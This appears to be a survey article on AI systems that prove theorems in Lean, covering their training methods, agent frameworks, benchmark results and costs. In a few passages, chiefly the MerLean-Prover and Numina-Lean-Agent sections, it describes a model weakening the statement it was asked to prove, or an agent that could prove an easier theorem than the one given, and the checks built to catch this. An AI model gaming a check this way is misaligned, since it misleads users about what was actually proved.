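When search alone fails to prove a problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem. Gemini takes the formal statement and writes variants, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Other software makes small changes to the hypotheses or the goal. Promising variants are used to generate more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the trained network then trains on the original problem and its variants by reinforcement learning, and stops once it proves the original problem.

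The table gives AlphaProof's results with four different amounts of compute. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry. The Putnam set contains 189 undergraduate competition problems that the team kept out of training.

| Average compute per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
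| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Moving from 12 TPU-hours of search to 500 TPU-days of training on variants used 1,000 times the compute and added about 15 points on the IMO set, or 38 problems. The earlier move from 2 minutes to 12 hours of search used 360 times the compute and added about 10 points. The table has no result for 500 TPU-days of search alone, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain came from the variants and how much from the extra compute. In the final results, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

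At the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the formal statements of the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of training on variants. Human contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Only five contestants solved problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

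### Long reasoning and correction

Kimina-Prover, from the research group Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works more like DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It receives a formal statement, reasons at length in a mixture of ordinary language and Lean, and then writes the whole proof. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores on the miniF2F test. The 72-billion-parameter preview solved 68.9% of the problems with 32 attempts at each and 80.7% with 8,192. A later version solved 84.0% with 32 attempts and 92.2% with test-time reinforcement learning, which *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes as adapting the model to a specific problem, as AlphaProof does. The compute used for the 92.2% score is unknown.

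A team led by researchers at Princeton developed Goedel-Prover-V2. They trained general models on proofs generated by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, producing versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They also made two main additions.

One addition is a supply of exercises at the right level of difficulty. A general language model writes easier versions or parts of problems the prover fails on, and harder versions of those it solves. Another model translates the new problems into Lean, and a filter discards those that look trivial or wrong. Failed proofs provide exercises too. Lean's `extract_goal` tactic turns an unsolved goal into a separate statement, and the prover's developers add both this statement and its negation to the training set, since nobody knows yet which is true.

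The other addition is the ability to correct rejected proofs. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the error messages and gets up to two chances to revise it. In reinforcement learning, half of the inputs were for writing a new proof and half were for a first revision.

With 32 attempts per problem, the larger model solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test without correction and 90.4% with it. Correction used up to a third more text per attempt, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. Doubling the attempts to 64 without correction gave 89.8%. Correction helped much more on PutnamBench, where it raised the number of problems solved with 32 attempts each from 43 to 57. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved fewer than 57 with 1,024 attempts each.

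Lin and colleagues also tested whether the error messages matter, this time allowing up to five revisions. Performance fell markedly when they told the model only that its proof had failed. With the messages, the model solved an average of 92.7% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, slightly more than it solved in 8,192 attempts without correction.

As training improved the model's performance on single attempts, its attempts became more alike, and its score over 32 attempts fell. Lin and colleagues restored some variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from.

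### Proving and keeping lemmas

In the Olympiad proof from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, intermediate claims such as `hq` exist only inside one attempt at one theorem. If the attempt fails, they disappear with it. The Chinese company ByteDance designed Seed-Prover to write such claims as separate lemmas before the main theorem. The claim `hq` would become something like this:

```lean
lemma q_ge_three (p q : ℤ) (hp : 1 < p) (hpq : p < q) : q ≥ 3 := by
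  omega
```

Lean can check this lemma without the rest of the proof. The software then stores it, and any later attempt can cite it. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes three ways of using these stored lemmas, at increasing cost:

- In the light setting, the model makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one 8 to 16 times, using Lean's errors and its own summaries of what went wrong. This takes one to two hours. It was enough for problem 2 of the 2022 IMO, which otherwise took 8,192 attempts.
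- In the medium setting, the system also runs a separate light search on each difficult lemma that the main attempt needs but has not proved. The finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.
- In the heavy setting, the model starts by proposing about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, it might guess that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each guess, and proposes more on the basis of what it has proved. After several days it has thousands of facts, and it passes a few hundred of the most promising to the medium setting.

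The heavy setting is useful when the model cannot find a route to the solution, because the conjectures need not belong to any plan. In ranking the facts it has proved, the system favours those that were hard to prove, since these often turned out to be crucial. It also discards facts that another model rates as irrelevant to the target. So the system makes its own conjectures, but uses them only to prove a theorem it has been given.

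ByteDance entered the 2025 IMO with Seed-Prover and a separate geometry program, and together they proved five of the six problems. Seed-Prover needed its heavy setting for problems 3 and 4. The geometry program solved problem 2 in two seconds, after people translated it into the program's own language.

### Calling Lean during the reasoning

Seed-Prover still wrote a complete proof before Lean checked any of it, while AlphaProof called Lean after every tactic. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that the first approach calls Lean too rarely and the second too often, and describes a model trained to decide when to call it.

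The model receives a formal statement, sometimes with a proof in ordinary language. As it reasons, it can submit a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for a theorem by meaning, or run a Python program to test an idea numerically. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the model can use it without writing it out again. An attempt may include up to 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens of text. The reward is 1 for a finished proof and −1 otherwise.

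During reinforcement learning, the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the average length from 28,000 to 17,000 tokens, while success on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Results on PutnamBench also improved. The model learned to search selectively, querying Mathlib about ten times per attempt on graduate-level algebra, where proofs depend on finding the right theorem, but only once or twice on Putnam problems.

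This model, working alone, solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems. The first Seed-Prover had solved 331 in its medium setting, with 18 days of computing per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip. On FATE-H, a set of 100 algebra problems at graduate level, the score rose from 35 to 57. On the harder FATE-X, at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above, it rose only from 9 to 10.

The complete system adds planning. One model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a second turns it into a Lean outline of lemmas that still contain `sorry`. The tool-using prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the second model revises the outline. If it can do neither, the system plans that lemma in the same way, recursively.

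A plan of this kind is useless if one lemma contains the whole difficulty, as `main` did in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's outline. The developers therefore trained the outlining model with a stricter reward. An outline gets a reward of 1 only if Lean accepts its structure, it has at least three lemmas, none of them looks false, and a grading model rates its quality at 0.7 or higher. The quality rating takes into account how much easier the lemmas are than the theorem. With planning, the system solved 88% of PutnamBench, 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X. It also proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours.

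Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic, also combines informal planning with formal search. A language model drafts an argument, divides it into lemmas and translates them into Lean. A tree search with a learned value estimate, as in AlphaProof, then looks for proofs of the lemmas, and the system revises the lemmas based on the results. Aristotle, with a separate solver for geometry, solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, a gold-medal standard.

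### Rewards for individual steps

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's training penalised every step of a rejected proof equally, although Lean's error report shows where the proof first failed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses that report to score each tactic.

In a rejected proof, every tactic before the first error receives the same score, and the failing tactic and all later ones receive a lower score. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, the average reward is 0.25 and each rejected proof has an advantage of −0.58. If tactics before the error score 0.5 and the rest score 0 (values chosen here for illustration), the first token of a tactic before the error gets −0.58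 + 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.33, and the first token of any other tactic gets −0.83. Training still discourages the tactics before the error, but less than the rest.

The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, the method raised the miniF2F score of STP-Lean, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters, from 56.7% to 59.2%, a gain of six problems. It raised the score of a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 by 0.6 points. On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, the changes ranged from a 0.1-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. One reason may be that a step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion, like the backwards rewrite in the worked example about addition.

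Even with step scores, the model has no accepted proof to learn from when every attempt at a theorem fails. In *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model then tries the theorem again, up to a fixed number of rounds, and any proof it finds gets extra training steps. Yan and colleagues report an 84% relative improvement on PutnamBench from their complete method, but relative gains can look large on a benchmark where small provers solve few problems.

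Lean can also slow training. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, measured a 1,050-second training step in which Lean took 420 seconds to check 1,024 proofs. They trained models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof, with 87.8% accuracy. In their hybrid scheme, Lean and the predictor start together, and when the predictor finishes after about 90 seconds, its predictions replace any checks Lean has not completed. This made training steps about 31% shorter, and the resulting prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F on the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a prover trained with Lean alone. Some rewards go to proofs that Lean would reject, so the method is suitable for training but not for certifying a result.

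### The falling cost of a proof

PutnamBench gives only a rough idea of how scores and computing use have changed, because the benchmark has grown and prover developers report their computing in different units.

| System | Published | PutnamBench problems solved | Compute per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, medium setting | July 2025 | 331 of 660 (50%) | 18 H20-days |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | August 2025 | 86 of 644 (13%) | 184 attempts with correction |
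| AlphaProof | November 2025 | 56% of 189 | 500 TPU-days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, complete system | December 2025 | 88% of 660 | Up to 10 H20-days |
| Leanstral 1.5 | July 2026 | 587 of 672 (87%) | About $4 |

The last row comes from *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), an open model from the French company Mistral AI. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 costs at least $300 per problem. By Mistral AI's count, Leanstral solved seven more problems than Seed-Prover, but the two are level as a share of the benchmark.

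Leanstral trained in two settings. In one, it submitted a proof or disproof, read Lean's errors and tried again. In the other, it edited files in a project, ran commands and used Lean to check the current goals. The second setting trained it to keep working on long tasks, and its scores depend heavily on how many tokens it can use. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 44 PutnamBench problems at 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 at 200,000, 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. It solved 87 problems on FATE-H and 34 on FATE-X, the hardest set, where the top score had hardly improved since Seed-Prover 1.5.

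In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) set out to learn how much of AlphaProof a university group could rebuild. Their model has 1 billion parameters and uses the same kind of search as AlphaProof, with a learned estimate of the remaining steps. They trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text, 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib and about 97,000 formal statements that other researchers had published. The final reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four AMD accelerators.

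NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test with 16 attempts per problem. HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system of the same type, scored lower with about 90 times as much computing. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof's published results took about 63,000 times as much computing as NanoProof, or 17,000 times counting only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. However, AlphaProof reached 96.3% with two minutes of search, and NanoProof is not yet strong enough for IMO or Putnam problems. NanoProof's main value is that its data, code and model are all public, so other groups can inspect and rerun everything.

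NanoProof gets some of its savings by deleting unnecessary tactics from finished proofs before the model learns from them. In one training run, it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. It also saves work by rejecting any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the same path, which removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

### The need for a formal statement

Each of these provers starts from a theorem stated in Lean, and writing that statement can be hard. At the 2024 IMO, experts failed to formalize problem 5 within the first day. Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state most Olympiad geometry problems, so the AlphaProof team used a separate system for them.

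A faulty statement can also waste a prover's effort or distort its score. Lin and colleagues had people examine a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier training set and found that over 80% were mistranslated. The Seed-Prover 1.5 team found significant errors in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, and had to remove several wrongly formalized questions from a collection of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A prover that can disprove statements will catch only some of these errors.

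These systems generate mathematics of their own (AlphaProof's variants, Goedel-Prover-V2's exercises and Seed-Prover's conjectures), but only for training or to help prove a given statement. Hubert and colleagues write that research also requires "theory building", in which mathematicians add new concepts to the library instead of working within a fixed one. They regard it as an open question how an AI system could acquire a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

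## Can general-purpose models prove theorems in Lean without special training?

General-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini can now prove harder theorems in Lean than most specialised provers, provided they can test and revise their work. They do badly without this. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave four such models 20 separate attempts at each of 100 Putnam problems, and each model solved only about 5 of the problems.

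How well a general-purpose model proves theorems in Lean depends mostly on the agent framework it runs in. "Without special training" here means that the framework's developers did not train the model on Lean. The company that made the model may well have done so, and the papers on these frameworks cannot rule that out.

### From theorem to lemmas

Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a framework built at Google around Gemini 3.1 Pro. It works as follows.

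1. The software gives Gemini a formal statement, along with any related lemmas it has stored.
2. Gemini writes a proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean, searching Mathlib for theorems it can cite.
3. Lean checks the proof. If it fails, Gemini reads the errors and tries to repair it.
4. If the repairs fail too, Gemini drafts a plan that reduces the statement to smaller lemmas, and turns the plan into a Lean outline. The outline must fully prove the statement from the lemmas, so only the lemmas may contain `sorry`.
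5. Lean checks the outline, and a separate call to Gemini judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the original statement.
6. The software returns to step 1 with each lemma. If it gets stuck on one, it backs up and tries another plan.

One problem LEAP solved concerns an infinite sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂, …, where c₀ is not zero. The task is to prove that for some k, the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + c_k x^k has fewer than k distinct real roots.

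Gemini's plan uses the number K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂. Suppose the polynomial has k different real roots, with k at least 2. For each root, multiply c_k by all the other roots. The squares of the resulting k numbers add up to K, by the standard formulas linking roots to coefficients. (For 2 − 3x + x², whose roots are 1 and 2, the numbers are 2 and 1, and 2² + 1² = 5 = 3² − 2 × 2 × 1.) The product of the squares is the square of a non-zero integer, so it is at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the squares therefore add up to at least k. So k is at most K, and any k larger than K solves the problem.

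The outline looks roughly like this, with shortened names and two lemmas merged. Here `realRoots c k` is the number of different real roots, and `N c` is the larger of 2 and K + 1.

```lean
lemma le_K (c : ℕ → ℤ) (hc : c 0 ≠ 0) (k : ℕ) (hk : 2 ≤ k)
    (h : ¬ realRoots c k < k) : k ≤ K c := by sorry
lemma two_le_N (c : ℕ → ℤ) : 2 ≤ N c := by sorry
lemma K_lt_N (c : ℕ → ℤ) : K c < N c := by sorry

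theorem few_roots (c : ℕ → ℤ) (hc : c 0 ≠ 0) :
    ∃ k, realRoots c k < k := by
  use N c
  by_contra h
  have h1 := le_K c hc (N c) (two_le_N c) h
  have h2 := K_lt_N c
  linarith
```

The theorem's proof sets k to `N c`, assumes that this value fails, and derives a contradiction. The lemmas `two_le_N` and `K_lt_N` are easy. Nearly all the mathematics is in `le_K`, for which Gemini made a further plan of seven smaller lemmas, including the inequality about means.

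Lean can't check whether an outline makes a problem easier, so step 5 includes a review by Gemini. Kung and colleagues tested the effect of this review on problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP solved the problem within two runs with the review, but failed in all eight runs without it. In one failure, Gemini unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back up, producing a lemma identical to the original goal, and Lean accepted each step. The experiment covers only one problem, though.

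### A graph of plans

LEAP stores its work as a graph. A statement can have several plans, and only one needs to succeed. A plan succeeds only when LEAP has proved all its lemmas. Suppose one plan for a theorem needs lemmas A and B, and another needs B and C. If LEAP proves B but gets stuck on A, it can switch to the second plan, where only C is left to prove. The software rejects any plan that would make a lemma depend on itself. Gemini can also add lemmas that the current plan doesn't need but a later one might.

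To measure how much sharing lemmas helps, Kung and colleagues also ran LEAP with separate branches that could not use each other's results. They used Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of 60 Olympiad-style problems with formal statements written by people who know Lean. The table also includes Hilbert, which combines Gemini with the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2, and Numina-Lean-Agent, a coding agent from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026).

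| System | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 single attempts | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single attempts | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 | 57% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 60% |
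| LEAP | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues describe Gemini's starting point as "under 10%", but their detailed results show 7 of 60, or 12%. LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, while the specialised system Aristotle solved 29. Google researchers built both LEAP and the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing. The comparison with Numina-Lean-Agent is useful because both systems had two runs and could use the same model. When both used Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved more than twice as many problems.

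LEAP's results also depend heavily on the subject. It solved every problem in algebra and number theory, but only 2 of the 8 advanced problems in combinatorics and 2 of the 14 in geometry.

Gemini's weakness in single attempts does not seem to come from a lack of mathematical ideas. When the researchers gave it a correct proof in ordinary language to translate into Lean, it still solved only 7 of the 60 problems in 128 attempts. Letting it revise its proofs helped much more. With one attempt and up to 20 revisions, Gemini solved 11 of the 30 basic problems, compared with 6 in 128 separate attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, whose training covered only two rounds of correction, solved 2 with revisions and 3 with separate attempts.

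### Repair, memory and search

LEAP has many parts, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Requena and colleagues built a much simpler agent, AxProverBase, and added its parts one at a time. The agent writes a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again, up to 50 times in the final version. When Lean accepts a proof, another call to the model checks that the theorem hasn't been changed.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to prove that if ab = −ba in a ring, then (a + b)² = a² + b². A ring is a system with addition and multiplication in which ab and ba may differ. The model first tried the tactic `ring`, which rearranges algebraic expressions but relies on ab and ba being equal. Lean reported that the tactic had made no progress. The model then wrote in its notes that `ring` does not work here, that the squares need expanding by hand, and that the intermediate claim ab + ba = 0 is correct.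 On its second attempt, it used Mathlib's distributive laws to expand (a + b)² into aa + ab + ba + bb and replaced ab + ba with 0, and Lean accepted the proof.

The main experiments used 100 randomly chosen Putnam problems. Letting the model repeatedly repair its proofs helped by far the most, even when it could see only its latest failure. Memory helped second most, and letting the model keep its own notes worked better than showing it its last five attempts. With notes, it proved on average 7% more theorems at a 20% lower cost. Searching Mathlib and the web helped least, but the researchers added search last, so it could only help with problems that repair and memory had left unsolved. Search might have looked more useful on its own.

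Memory and search together roughly halved the number of attempts that failed because of a wrong name, such as a theorem that does not exist, but hardly changed the number that failed with unsolved goals. The agent spent less of its effort on getting names right and more on the proof.

The choice of underlying model also made a large difference. Claude and Gemini models had performed about equally in single attempts, but inside AxProverBase the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems. Many of Gemini's failures had little to do with mathematics. Gemini tried to load library files that Lean could not find, often because they belonged to older versions of Mathlib. This happened in 56% of failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% by Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.4% by Claude Opus 4.5. A model's single-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in an agent framework.

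LEAP was less sensitive to the choice of model than Numina-Lean-Agent. It solved 27 of the 30 basic problems with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and Gemini as an adviser, and 25 with Gemini alone. Numina-Lean-Agent's score on the basic problems fell from 23 to 13 when Gemini replaced Claude.

### Coding agents with Lean tools

Numina-Lean-Agent starts from Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and adds tools for inspecting Lean's goals, searching its libraries and consulting other models. *Lea* (2026) calls this one of the two dominant approaches to formalizing research mathematics. Numina-Lean-Agent chooses which tool to use and when, whereas LEAP's software sets the order of work.

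Numina-Lean-Agent solved 4 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition without an informal prover, and 11 with one. The informal prover consists of two copies of Gemini 3 Pro, one of which writes a proof in ordinary language while the other criticises it, for up to 20 rounds. A small test on problem B4 suggests that the criticism helps. The agent completed its formal proof when the informal prover revised its work over 5 rounds, but failed when the prover started afresh in each of 10 rounds.

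The remaining problem, A5, took 34 hours and cost about $1,000, compared with about $50 for a typical problem. The agent succeeded when a subagent, a separate run with its own short context, worked on the key lemma alone. Liu and colleagues write that they adopted this strategy because the model had got stuck on the lemma in several earlier experiments. On the Lean community's forum, Joseph Myers asked whether people had chosen the budgets and the subagent after seeing earlier attempts fail, which would make the result "more like a human/AI collaboration". Liu, the lead author, replied in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026) that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards and that the agent had separated the lemma on its own initiative. This reply is hard to reconcile with the paper, and readers can't tell from a perfect score alone how much people steered the work.

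Numina-Lean-Agent can also change a lemma that is false. While formalizing a recent research paper, it found that an inequality failed in dimension zero unless a certain parameter was also zero, and it added that condition to the lemma. This is more flexible than searching for a proof and a disproof in parallel, as AlphaProof does. Adding a condition to a helper lemma is safe because any proof that cites the lemma must then establish the condition. But if an agent could also change the main theorem, it could prove something easier than what it was asked to prove.

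*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system built around revisions of this kind. Its plan lists statements in order of dependence, and the model works on one at a time. If the model can't prove a statement, a fresh call to the model checks whether the statement is true. If it is false, the planner rewrites it. If it is true, another call decides whether to split it into smaller statements or try again. When Lean accepts a proof, a further check compares the Lean statement with the one in the plan, in case the model has weakened it.

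For a theorem of Burnside about groups of prime degree, the plan started with 6 statements and grew to 12, 21 and finally 32. The checks caught one statement that the model had weakened and another that was false because it lacked a hypothesis. Plans can also grow too long. On another theorem, one run produced a plan of 58 statements and took 17 hours, while eight other runs took about four hours each.

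With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean-Prover proved 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, although one proof took 40 minutes longer than the four-hour limit. The best earlier open-source system had proved 8, and Claude Code without additions had proved 4. Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from a published leaderboard, so part of MerLean-Prover's lead may come from using a newer model. MerLean-Prover was also expensive, at an average of $118 per theorem solved.

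### What is left for specialised provers

The results above come from models released before the autumn of 2026. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks that involve proving properties of software. These tasks depend on each project's own definitions as well as on Mathlib. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with no special tools for Lean, solved between 93 and 100 of them, depending on the model and its settings. Aristotle's published score is 69, though its conditions may have differed.

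Lwin's framework raised all these scores to 100, which makes its value hard to measure. An elaborate framework can do worse than a simple one. With the same Claude model, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 86 tasks for $2,011, while Claude Code alone solved 96 for $157. The comparison is not exact, because Numina-Lean-Agent had one long attempt per task and Claude Code had up to eight. The choice of coding agent also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks in Codex and 67 in OpenCode.

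Specialised provers kept their lead for longer in graduate-level algebra. AxProverBase, using Claude Opus 4.5, solved 66% of the problems in FATE-H and 24% of those in FATE-X. Seed-Prover 1.5, which used far more computing, and Leanstral 1.5 both scored at least 9 percentage points higher on each set. Claude Opus 4.5 is a general-purpose model from 2025, so these results don't show that specialised provers still lead.

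Low cost used to be the other advantage of small trained provers, but recent figures no longer show a clear advantage, at least for competition problems. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across several benchmarks, compared with about $4 for Leanstral on PutnamBench. By October, Lwin had solved all of PutnamBench with Claude Opus 5 for an average of $4.72 per problem. Lwin also lists an agent based on the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4 that solved the whole benchmark at a reported $0.17 per problem.

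A model with cheaper tokens can produce a more expensive proof. Li and colleagues tried MerLean-Prover with Claude Haiku, a small general-purpose model whose tokens cost a fifteenth as much as those of Opus. On one theorem, Haiku needed nine statements and its proof cost $26, compared with three statements and $14 for Opus. Haiku failed to finish two harder theorems within 12 hours.

General models and trained provers can also share the work. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks at problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Most benchmarks write the answer into the formal statement, which gives the prover a large hint. In this system, a general model finds the answer in ordinary language and inserts it into the statement, which Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove. The paper reports that on PutnamBench problems, leading general models found the right answer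 more than 80% of the time, while formal provers proved fewer than 10% of the theorems.

Developers of trained provers have also adopted the methods of agent frameworks. *OProver* (2026) describes two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that learned from whole sequences of failed proofs, Lean errors and repairs. Both look up similar proofs as they work. With 32 attempts per problem, the larger model scored highest among open provers of its type on three of five benchmarks, including PutnamBench.

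## What do the benchmark scores measure?

Four of the benchmarks mentioned so far cover most of the range from school exercises to doctoral mathematics.

miniF2F is the oldest and easiest, with 488 problems, half of them for testing. PutnamBench, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2024, takes its problems from the Putnam competition, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. It began with 640 problems and now has 672. FATE-H and the harder FATE-X have 100 algebra problems each. One FATE-X problem asks for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, which mathematicians first found in the 1950s. *FormalQualBench*, from the company Math, Inc., has only 23 theorems, at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

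A typical miniF2F problem comes from the 1962 IMO:

```lean
theorem imo_1962_p2 (x : ℝ) (h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x) (h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1)
    (h₂ : 1 / 2 < Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1)) :
    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8 := by sorry
```

The system has to show that if √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2, then x is at least −1 and less than 1 − √31/8. The lower bound follows directly from `h₁`. For the upper bound, let t = 1 − x, so that √(2 + t) − √(2 − t) > 1/2. Then t must be positive, and squaring both sides gives 4 − 2√(4 − t²) > 1/4. So √(4 − t²) < 15/8, which means t² > 31/64 and t > √31/8.

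### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists dated results for miniF2F. The table below combines some of these with leading results on the harder benchmarks. Aleph Prover is a system from the company Logical Intelligence. MAESTRO, described in *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), is an agent framework developed largely at Amazon. Its row gives its highest score with any of four general-purpose models.

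| Date | System | miniF2F test | PutnamBench | FATE-X | FormalQualBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | | | |
| December 2024 | HunyuanProver | 68.4% | | | |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 | | |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 331 of 657 | | |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 99.2% | 462 of 660 | | |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | | 580 of 660 | 33 of 100 | |
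| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | | 668 of 672 | | |
| May 2026 | MerLean-Prover | | | | 10 of 23 |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | 587 of 672 | 34 of 100 | |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | | 672 of 672 | | |
| October 2026 | MAESTRO | | 669 of 672 | 91 of 100 | 17 of 23 |

miniF2F and PutnamBench are now too easy to separate the best systems. The rise on FATE-X is more recent and owes a lot to better general-purpose models. Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5 without MAESTRO, proved 77 of the FATE-X problems and 13 of the theorems in FormalQualBench.

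Developers keep adding harder problem sets. arXivLean consists of theorems from recent research papers, and MAESTRO with Claude Fable 5 proved 60 of the 89 theorems in the benchmark's March and June 2026 releases. The public Lean AI formalization leaderboard accepts new problems from outside contributors. Axiom Math's prover was in first place there in September, with 264 problems solved.

### The budget behind a score

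Aleph Prover reached its perfect score by spending more on the problems it had failed. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that it solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a limit of $100 each, another 137 with a limit of $300, and 31 more with a limit of $1,000. Logical Intelligence reported that by August a further run with an extra $500 per problem had solved the remaining problems.

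| | Problems solved | Mean cost | Highest cost | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 668 | $68 | $1,012 | 6 h 5 min | 69 h 29 min |
| August 2026 | 672 | $74 | $1,469 | 6 h 9 min | 69 h 29 min |

The total cost was just under $50,000, about 30% of it for the last 35 problems. In January the company described the result as a single attempt per problem, but an agent's attempt can be very long. On one problem, Aleph called Lean 37,061 times.

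For a prover that writes whole proofs independently, the budget is the number of attempts. By the formula for pass@k, a 1% chance per attempt becomes 27.5% over 32 attempts and almost 100% over 1,024. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance per attempt on 30 of 100 problems, a 1% chance on another 40, and no chance on the rest. Its expected scores are:

- pass@1: 30 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.01 = 15.4%
- pass@32: 30 + 40 × 0.275 = 41%
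- pass@1,024: 30 + 40 = 70%

The model is the same in all three cases. Most of the increase comes from problems that it fails 99 times out of 100.

Repeated runs matter less for current agents, at least on one new benchmark. *AutoformBench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on 72 problems drawn from 24 textbooks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 problems in each run and 45 different problems across the three runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 in each run and 39 different problems across the three. Each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of the 72 problems.

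The length and depth of each run can still change the score greatly. Larger token limits raised Leanstral 1.5's PutnamBench score 13-fold. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved zero to two of the six 2026 IMO problems at its low reasoning setting, three or four at medium, and all six in every run at extra-high. A pass@1 score should therefore be reported with its token or dollar budget.

### Misstated problems

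Some Lean statements in benchmarks differ from the problems they are supposed to represent. Aleph had both the English and Lean versions of each PutnamBench problem, and it found and corrected mismatches in 28 problems. Logical Intelligence's staff checked the corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28.

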